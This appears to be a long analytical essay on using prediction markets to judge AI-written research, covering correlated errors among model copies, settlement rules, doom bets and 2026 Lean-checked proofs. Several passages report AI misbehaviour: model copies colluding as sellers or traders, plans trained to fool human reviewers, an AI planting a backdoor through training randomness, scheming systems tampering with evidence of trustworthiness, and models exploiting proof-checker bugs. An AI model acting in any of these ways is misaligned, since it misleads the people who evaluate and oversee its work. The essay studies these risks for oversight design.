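Agreement between different models still has some value. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a test in which several models judged twelve candidate solutions to each problem, all written by the same model. On benchmarks where scores had room to improve, selecting solutions by agreement across models was more reliable than any other method tested, except one that was given the answers. The method helped because the models made different errors, and the errors they shared limited the improvement.

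Begin and colleagues ran a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, traded under Hanson's rule on questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next, so accurate copies could gain influence. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy alone, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better. In a market settled by audits, a trader can make money by correcting a mistake the others share only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself.

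Begin and colleagues attribute the correlation to preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. When they compared models before and after this training, the correlation had risen from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found no such increase when they trained three small models with a different method; the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Questions about popular misconceptions may also make models look more alike than questions about proofs would.

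Both groups of researchers recommend mixing models. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, compared with 0.68 between copies of one model. Giving copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five small open models to six leading ones, which made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger group's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so a sponsor who wants independent traders may have to accept weaker ones.

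Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also suggest using a small set of trusted answers to measure which judges err together. A sponsor who audits a few solutions could similarly give less weight to agreement between traders that misjudged the same ones. Begin and colleagues add that markets might require traders to disclose which model they run on.

### Collusion between copies

Copies of one model may also coordinate in ways that harm the sponsor. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), copies of a DeepSeek model played competing sellers. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to settle into collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers did not do so within 1,000 rounds in any of the ten runs. Adding copies made collusion harder in this experiment, but it did not reduce shared errors in the market that Begin and colleagues tested.

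AI traders in financial markets can collude without exchanging messages. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises simulations by Dou and colleagues in which AI speculators learned to react too weakly to their own information, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. In some markets, the threat of punishment sustained this behaviour. In others, the speculators had all learned the same biased way of trading, and the bias persisted even where prices were otherwise efficient.

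Holding back information in this way would not help colluders in a research market that uses Hanson's rule and settles by audit. Their combined winnings depend only on the first and last prices, so as a group they earn the most by moving the price all the way to what they believe. This no longer holds if they also gain from a high price outside the market, for example if training rewards their model when sponsors accept its proofs.

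Self-resolving markets are much more exposed than audited ones to errors that all the traders share. Suppose a proof has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, and copies of one model all state 0.99. With the liquidity parameter b at 100 dollars, the copy that moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.99 earns about 64 dollars, because the payout depends on the last copy's forecast, which is also 0.99. If an audit settled the market, the same move would lose an average of about 161 dollars. The copies don't need to communicate, since the same model given the same proof will often produce the same answer.

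A sponsor could forbid messages between traders, but copies could still coordinate through prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for punishment by checking how AI traders respond when one departs from the common price. Some agents trained for the study learned to respond to price cuts, which can sustain collusion between copies. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that deployed trading systems are safe, and that designers could learn from a published test what an auditor will look for.

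## The sceptical case: a market can only forecast a judgement

The sceptics' argument applies even to traders whose errors are fully independent. It has three premises:

1. A market pays traders for predicting settlement, whatever the truth is.
2. Where a bad solution can fool the judges who settle the contracts, the most profitable forecast is the fooled verdict.
3. For some solutions, the only test that would expose the judges' mistake comes too late to pay anyone.

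If all three hold, a price may forecast the judges' verdict very well, but it is no better evidence than the verdict itself.

A trader might think an AI-written plan has a 10 per cent chance of being sound but, because it reads well, an 80 per cent chance of winning approval from the expert panel that will judge it next month. If the price of approval is 0.50 and the liquidity parameter b is 100 dollars, she can expect to make about 19 dollars by moving the price to 0.80 and to lose about 117 dollars by moving it to 0.10. She therefore moves it to 0.80, although she thinks the plan is probably unsound.

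She can also profit by buying contracts against approval at 50 cents each and then showing the panel what is wrong with the plan. If her explanation cuts the chance of approval to 30 per cent, each contract is worth 70 cents. So a market gives people a reason to correct the judges, which weakens the sceptics' case where the judges can understand the correction. But traders who bet on approval have an equal reason to persuade the judges that the correction is wrong.

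Judges may also be much less accurate on solutions chosen to win their approval. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that choosing whatever looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. If ten of 1,000 plans are sound, and judges approve those ten along with 5 per cent of the others, they approve about 60 plans, of which one in six is sound. If developers then train their AI systems to win approval until 30 per cent of the unsound plans get through, the judges approve about 307 plans, of which only one in 31 is sound. A market that forecast every verdict perfectly would price all 307 at 1. Someone replied in the same discussion that it is very unclear how big this problem is for real research.

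### Plans for a superintelligent system

The sceptics' best example is a plan to ensure that a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people, is safe. Researchers call this task alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want. Some of them hope AI systems will do much of the work, and somebody would then have to judge the results.

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, that verifying a solution is easier than generating one in most domains. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that alignment is different. If an AI system predicts how a protein folds, a laboratory can check the shape with crystallography. An AI system that proposes an alignment method can also predict how a new system will behave while it is too weak to do harm, and those predictions may all come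 true. But if the method is wrong, everyone dies once the developers make the new system so powerful that only its alignment keeps people safe.

Yudkowsky also pointed to his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. People had argued for ten years about which of them to believe and still couldn't tell, although Yudkowsky considers both honest. Patel thought it would be easy to tell if each wrote a concrete solution in pseudocode. Yudkowsky replied that judging the pseudocode would be much harder than looking for security flaws in an operating system, because people could not tell from the code what happens once the system becomes dangerously intelligent.

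*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that the difficulty lies with the person who orders the work. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client knows too little to see that this is impossible. Such a client may hire someone equally ignorant, or an expert whose work looks right but hides its problems. Trial and error won't help, because the client doesn't notice the failures. Wentworth then imagines a developer who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal. The developer's colleagues inspect the model, find that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trust the answer. But the model has only produced text that would plausibly follow such a question, so the answer has no bearing on whether the proposal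 is safe.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth were discussing checking in general, not markets, but their arguments apply to a market through whoever settles the contracts. A market does avoid one of Wentworth's problems, which is that a client needs some expertise to recognise an expert. A market's sponsor can let the experts identify themselves by betting. But she still has to choose a judge, and if she chooses a bad one, experts who bet on the truth will lose money to traders who can predict the judge's decision.

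### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the best-known reply in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022. He argues that evaluating work is easier than generating it in many fields, including formal problems, sports and smartphones, and probably in alignment research too. He cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviewers need about 12 hours in total to assess it. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

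This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also measures consistency, not correctness, since two committees can make the same mistake. The sceptics can also accept that checking a paper is easier than writing one, because settling a market requires a judge who is usually right, and checking can be much easier than writing but still too hard for the judge.

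Leike himself lists exceptions. Most buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them, and poor products are often common in that market. An AI system that secretly controlled the random numbers used in training could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later. A reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If AI-written code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Yudkowsky's example combines these difficulties because the author may be hostile and nobody can safely run the final test.

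But Leike also describes a way to measure how easily judges are fooled. Researchers insert flaws into AI-written answers and count how many the judges find. A sponsor could test a panel this way before letting it settle any contracts, and could give it AI help if it did badly. In one experiment that Leike cites, a model's critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found alone. The method can't measure how often judges miss kinds of flaws that nobody yet knows how to insert.

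Jonathan Paulson objected in a reply to Wentworth's post that Apple makes good iPhones even though Tim Cook, then its head, could not design one himself. Another reader, DirectedEvolution, added that anyone can see whether a phone makes calls or whether astronauts have come back from the Moon, so President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a Moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket. Wentworth answered that outsourcing mostly works for standardised products, or for leaders who could have done any single part of the work. DirectedEvolution agreed that alignment currently has no test like the return of the astronauts.

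DirectedEvolution also argued that if people can't hand alignment research over to AI systems, they can't solve the problem themselves either, because they wouldn't recognise a solution. Wentworth replied that people can check more of an AI system's work as they come to understand alignment better, so he advises anyone who hopes to hand over the problem to study it first. This is a reason for a market to settle late. A panel in 2040 may catch mistakes that a panel in 2026 would miss, and traders who expect the later panel to settle their contracts have to forecast its verdict. However, developers may need to decide about a plan long before 2040.

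In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, debate the results and test their explanations with more experiments. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research, such as an overall argument that a system is safe, is harder to judge because people can only think about it and argue, and their disagreements tend to persist.

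A sponsor could settle contracts on the first two kinds of work with a measurement or a further experiment, so the sceptics' argument is weak there. For conceptual research, she would have only a panel's opinion to settle them with. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments alone will be enough to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such systems could then run many more experiments on ways of helping people to judge conceptual work. He still expects conceptual research to matter for making a superintelligent system safe.

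Carlsmith adds that people judge work partly by who produced it. A reader may trust a textbook on string theory because she trusts the physicists who wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, but they may lack such evidence about an AI system. They can look for it by studying how the system behaves on tasks they can check, or by examining its internal workings. But a scheming system, one that seeks power while pretending to cooperate, could interfere with this evidence too.

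### Tests before the last one

Others doubt that the important test comes only at the end. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that AI systems will probably improve fairly smoothly, so developers will gain experience with each generation and can fix what is missing before the next. The commenter grants that the argument could fail if AI systems start to improve themselves without people involved. Someone replying to *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* in November 2025 accepted that no model was yet reliably smarter than people, but proposed using current models, which they considered very well aligned, to monitor the next generation.

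If they are right, a market could settle a contract on each new generation soon after its release. Those results would be useful if methods that would fail on a superintelligent system usually fail earlier in a milder way. Yudkowsky expects the opposite, that a bad method may pass every test until the system is too powerful to correct. In that case the early contracts would pay the same for good and bad methods, so their prices couldn't help anyone tell them apart.

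### Payments that come late

Long waits distort prices even when a reliable test will eventually settle the contracts. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar due in 20 years is worth 38 cents today. A trader who is 80 per cent sure that a plan will pass its final test pays for a contract now but collects the dollar only at settlement. If the prices of "it works" and "it fails" add up to a dollar, she will buy "it works" only below about 30 cents, and "it fails" only when "it works" costs more than about 92 cents.

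| Years until settlement | Value today of a dollar | Buys "it works" below | Buys "it fails" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

If the trader has to wait one year, she will trade unless the price is close to her estimate, but if she has to wait 20 years, she has no reason to trade at any price between 0.30 and 0.92.

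A sponsor can fix much of this by investing the traders' money until settlement. If the winning contracts pay a dollar plus 20 years of returns, the trader will again buy at any price below 0.80. But the traders have to trust whoever manages the fund for those 20 years.

Some people bet over long periods anyway. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033, which is a fairly clear settlement rule. At those odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent.

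In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a longer bet with a much vaguer rule. Karnofsky, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically for better or worse, wins $5,000 if certain extreme outcomes become plausible by the end of 2044. The terms let Caplan decide what is plausible, so Karnofsky is also betting on Caplan's judgement.

### Contracts that nobody survives to collect

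If a failed plan would kill the traders, a contract on failure is worthless to whoever holds it. Suppose a trader gives a plan only a 10 per cent chance of working and expects everyone to die if it fails. The price of "it works" is 0.50, and b is 100 dollars. If she raises the price to 0.99, she gains about 68 dollars if the plan works. She loses about 391 dollars if it fails, but the loss doesn't matter to her because she expects to be dead. An optimist would make the same trade. The price therefore rises towards 1 whatever traders believe about the plan, held back only by those who would rather spend or invest their money in the meantime. Two plans could both trade near 1 even if one were much more dangerous than the other.

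Prices on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, offer weak evidence that the settlement rule matters for such questions. In September 2024, the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* also listed two questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. One stood at 7 per cent, while the other, on which the site would cancel all bets in 2027, stood at 12 per cent. However, the two questions may simply have attracted different traders.

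To get around the problem of collecting, Hanson proposes in *Refuge Markets* that people trade tickets to refuges, shelters where they could survive a disaster. A ticket keeps its value until very near the end, so a rise in its price would be a warning. If prices rose whenever a certain policy looked likely, that would be a reason to avoid the policy. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he suggests comparing the price of a place in a refuge with the price of one in a resort. He adds that refuges don't have to be certain to honour their tickets, as long as the chance that they will doesn't depend much on the policy. But tickets work only for disasters that a refuge could protect people from, and a hostile superintelligence might be able to reach a shelter.

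Many disasters would leave survivors, and *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* accepts that markets might survive some of them too. Its objection is instead that a rational trader who bets on a disaster makes money only if it happens. If the market price implies a 1 per cent risk and careful research shows it is 2 per cent, the researcher can double her money on average. But she will lose her whole stake 98 times in 100, so she may decide that the research isn't worth doing.

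### Paying the pessimist in advance

Another solution is to pay the pessimist before the disaster. Caplan (2017) records such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. The early payment gives Yudkowsky the use of $100 before any disaster, and Caplan doubles his money if none occurs by the deadline.

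Ignoring interest, the bet favours Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of disaster is above 50 per cent and Caplan if he thinks it is lower. But the two payments are 13 years apart, and Caplan points out that at a real interest rate of 5.5 per cent he could have doubled his $100 in that time without betting. He says he sees the bet mainly as one on real rates staying below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

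*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, this time with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The table shows the chance of disaster at which each bet breaks even, treating the second bet as lasting four full years.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Colbourn's bet (4 years) |
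|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 27 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 6 per cent | 39 per cent |

At 5 per cent interest, Yudkowsky's side of the bet makes financial sense for anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 6 per cent. Colbourn's makes sense only above 39 per cent, so taking it is much better evidence of a strong belief.

People also make these bets for reasons other than money. Yudkowsky commented that his bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about AI. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 keur that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet that Colbourn had made in 2024. His opponent, Vasco Grilo, paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation,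 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger.

Readers asked why Colbourn hadn't borrowed the money instead. One reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, estimated that he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular. The bet also depends on trust. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he received at least 60 per cent of the promised payment, and he expected to receive 90 per cent. Colbourn had looked into using his house as collateral for such payments, but heard that the contract probably couldn't be enforced. Setting aside €20,000 in cash would defeat the purpose, because a pessimist who receives €10,000 and locks up €20,000 has less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. Prepaid bets are therefore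 better suited to people who know and trust each other than to an anonymous market.

A sponsor could try to use prepaid bets to estimate the risk of an alignment plan. An optimist and a pessimist would agree on terms that take effect only if developers use the plan. The optimist would pay the pessimist $100 on the day they do, and the pessimist would repay a larger sum ten years later if people were still alive. At 5 per cent interest, $100 grows to $163 in ten years, so an optimist who sees a 2 per cent chance of disaster would want at least $166 back, and a pessimist who sees a 50 per cent chance could offer up to $326. But if a bank will lend the pessimist $100 on the same ten-year terms for $163, she has no reason to offer the optimist more, and they won't bet. Even if they do bet, the optimist can win when the plan is bad, because the AI system may take more than ten years to cause harm.

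## What settlement establishes

The importance of the sceptics' argument depends on how often contracts settle incorrectly. If a contract settles on a check that is almost never wrong, forecasting the result of the check is nearly the same as forecasting the truth. Several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 show how closely a check can match the truth.

### The Riemann hypothesis

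The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which mathematicians picture as a point on a plane, and returns another. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function is zero only at points on one vertical line. The positions of these zeros determine how much the count of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof. He published the 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. Newspapers reported a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also admitted the code was "full of garbage", though it compiles.

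Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to read such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI system:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
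4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Nobody could prove it, and the mistake would soon be noticed. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous for a market. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and a very short proof would compile.

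The maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four questions within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the export, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them.

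Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own record of the checks. It covers all 175,187 files of the proof and shows that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). One of the independent checkers took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

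The fourth question had become more pressing during the year. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and AI models had become good at finding bugs in it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries, in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen one do this without being told to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set theory are sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

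James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent" on the day of the announcement, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He called Lean a robust checker but warned that people have to make sure it is proving what they want it to prove. The Riemann hypothesis is about as favourable a case as there could be for this check, because Mathlib's definition fits on one line and Alpöge didn't write it.

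Other theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard describes a machine-checked proof that the company Axiom produced with AI. It proves the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Settling a contract on either one would depend partly on whether somebody had read the definitions properly.

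### What is left to bet on

Even with a proof this thoroughly checked, a market's result depends on the contract's wording. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept the result.

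| The contract pays if | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of Mathlib's statement | Condition met |
| Lean accepts the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function | Condition met, according to Sutherland's record |
| Lean accepts the corresponding conjecture for all broader families of L-functions | Condition not met |
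| The Clay Institute awards its prize | Impossible before late November 2028 |

The second and third rows matter because mathematicians use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims of different breadth. If a sponsor wrote only that term into a contract, traders would argue over which claim she meant.

A market on the first contract could have been useful for about a day, between the announcement and the certificate. Suppose the price had been 0.98, in line with Maynard's estimate, and the liquidity parameter b had been 100 dollars. A trader who ran the checks herself and raised the price to 0.999 would have earned about 1.90 dollars. After the certificate, she could have added almost nothing. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at about zero.

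Traders could still bet on when someone will write a readable proof, or on whether the Clay Institute will pay. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge conceded he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, so a readable account may take a long time. But such bets would be forecasts of what mathematicians will do, and would add no evidence about whether the theorem is true. The blog thezvi did not wait for the institute before counting Matt Schwartz as the winner of $200 he staked in December 2024 on a proof by the end of 2026.

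### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had found a proof of blowup, which it released with Lean code. In the proof, an outside force sets an initially motionless fluid moving. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the official statement of the prize problem allows such a force. The Clay Institute said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

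Reports conflict about what people have checked since then, partly because two results go by the same name. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. In their proof, a computer builds an approximate solution, and they then show that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof comes with a Lean formalisation but needs more work before it is properly written. Hindustan Times reports that the two had not yet released a file of numerical data on which a key step depends, so nobody else could check the result in full. The newspaper also says that no outsider has checked "the Navier-Stokes claim", which seems to mean this later result.

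Its other article claims that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed the formal statement of either the Riemann proof or the new Navier-Stokes proof. The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities contradicts this for Riemann. A contract that settled on "credible press reports" could therefore have resolved either way, depending on which article the judge read.

The evidence on OpenAI's own proof is more favourable. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written the day after the announcement, reported that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean. A month later, Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) listed blowup with an outside force among formalised theorems, along with Fermat's Last Theorem. Both mentions are brief, and they are weaker evidence than the itemised certificate for the Riemann hypothesis.

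In the most detailed examination, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, the critics Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different proofs. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the same quantity in different ways and by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object only to treating the code as a check of the paper.

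They show with a school-level example how this can happen. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately flawed proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean code proves the theorem, but the proof they submitted is still wrong.

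A sponsor therefore has to decide whether her contract is about a theorem or a particular argument for it. Once someone has confirmed the formal statement, the Lean code could settle "a fluid under an outside force can blow up" almost as firmly as it settled the Riemann hypothesis, but it could not settle "OpenAI's paper is correct". This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives, because Lean has checked only a version with five. She could use a market to estimate whether the stronger lemma is sound. An expert who reads that page, or a separate Lean proof of the lemma as written, could settle the contract.

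Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can faithfully translate mathematical prose into Lean, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. A particular translation can still succeed, and a careful reader can often tell whether a specific lemma matches its Lean version, just as programmers often know that a specific program will stop.

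### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, which leaves about 400 without any. OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which algebraists have tried to settle since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. Buzzard considers this impressive but much less than the conjecture. A contract that pays if "the paper has a verified Lean proof" might still pay out for this paper.

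That leaves about 250 theorems whose code does at least state the main result. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically put these through all four of his questions, but he saw no reason to expect failures. The remaining work is mostly routine. Someone has to compile the code and compare the statements, and a person who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the definitions. Traders in a market on these papers would be forecasting the result of a check that a sponsor could simply run, although the largest projects need unusually powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

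A market is more useful for the 400 papers without code. Retractions count only the errors that somebody has already found, so three retractions among 400 papers do not show that more than 99 per cent are correct. If no one has read most of the papers closely, the true share could be much lower. Traders who look for gaps would help a reader decide which papers to trust provisionally and which to formalise first.

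Settling those contracts in Lean creates a problem because a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but the absence of one does not show that it is false. Suppose traders think a theorem has a 95 per cent chance of being correct and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that someone will formalise it by the end of 2027. A contract that pays $1 if a Lean proof exists by then is worth 57 cents. A reader who took 0.57 as the chance that the theorem is correct would greatly underestimate it. The price would be lower still for a theorem in a field that Mathlib hardly covers, even if the theorem were just as likely to be correct.

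A sponsor could reduce this gap by promising to fund a serious attempt to formalise each paper she selects at random. She could also add a second contract that pays if someone finds an error that invalidates the paper's main theorem. If neither contract pays, the paper would remain undecided, and she would have to refund the bets or let a panel of experts settle them.

### When people give the verdict

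Before proof checkers could handle large theorems, mathematicians relied entirely on such panels. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* studied the proof for four years and said they were 99 per cent certain of it. Hales was not satisfied, and in 2003 he began a project to have a computer check every step, which finished in 2014. A market settled by the referees would have paid out more than ten years before the computer check was finished, while the referees still had a small doubt.

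Experts can also change their minds within hours. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading it for months and called it credible, with no major gaps. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. The problems may be repairable, and Masullo had said that the draft was unfit for submission. But a contract that settled on the opinion of the best-informed reader that morning would have relied on a judgement that looked much weaker by the evening.

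Experts sometimes never agree on whether a proof is correct. The abc conjecture says roughly that when whole numbers a and b have no common factor, their sum c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, so c is slightly larger. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof in 2012 that runs to hundreds of pages and uses a theory he invented. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto and concluded that one step fails and that small changes could not repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021, a journal published by his institute printed the proof. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

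A contract that paid on publication in a peer-reviewed journal would have settled as "yes". One judged by Scholze would have settled as "no", and one that required broad agreement among number theorists would have stayed open. Traders would forecast something different under each rule, and none of the three outcomes establishes whether the proof is correct. A Lean version that passed all four of Buzzard's tests would show that the conjecture is true, but it would leave the dispute over Mochizuki's written argument open unless it followed that argument step by step.

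Outside mathematics, human judgement is often the only way to verify a solution. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering work, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

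Those researchers were unusually well qualified because they had already worked on the same questions, but having their own answers may have made them harsher towards a different approach. A rejection can mean that a paper reports a false finding, supports a true one with weak evidence, or answers a question that nobody needed answered. If a sponsor's contract pays when the original researchers accept the work, its price combines all three possibilities. The sponsor would learn more from separate contracts, such as one on whether a repeated experiment gives the same result and another on whether the researchers consider the result important. Only the first could settle on something other than their opinion. The study also covered just two papers, so it provides little evidence of how often AI-written research of this kind would be rejected.

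### Disputed contracts

Commercial platforms have to settle contracts even when people disagree about the facts. In early 2025, Polymarket let anyone propose an outcome by putting up a deposit. If nobody challenged the proposal within about two hours, it stood. Repeated challenges sent the question to a vote among owners of a digital token called UMA, and voters in the minority lost a small part of their holdings. This pays voters for agreeing with each other, much as a self-resolving market pays traders, so a voter who cares only about her tokens will vote for whichever answer she expects to win.

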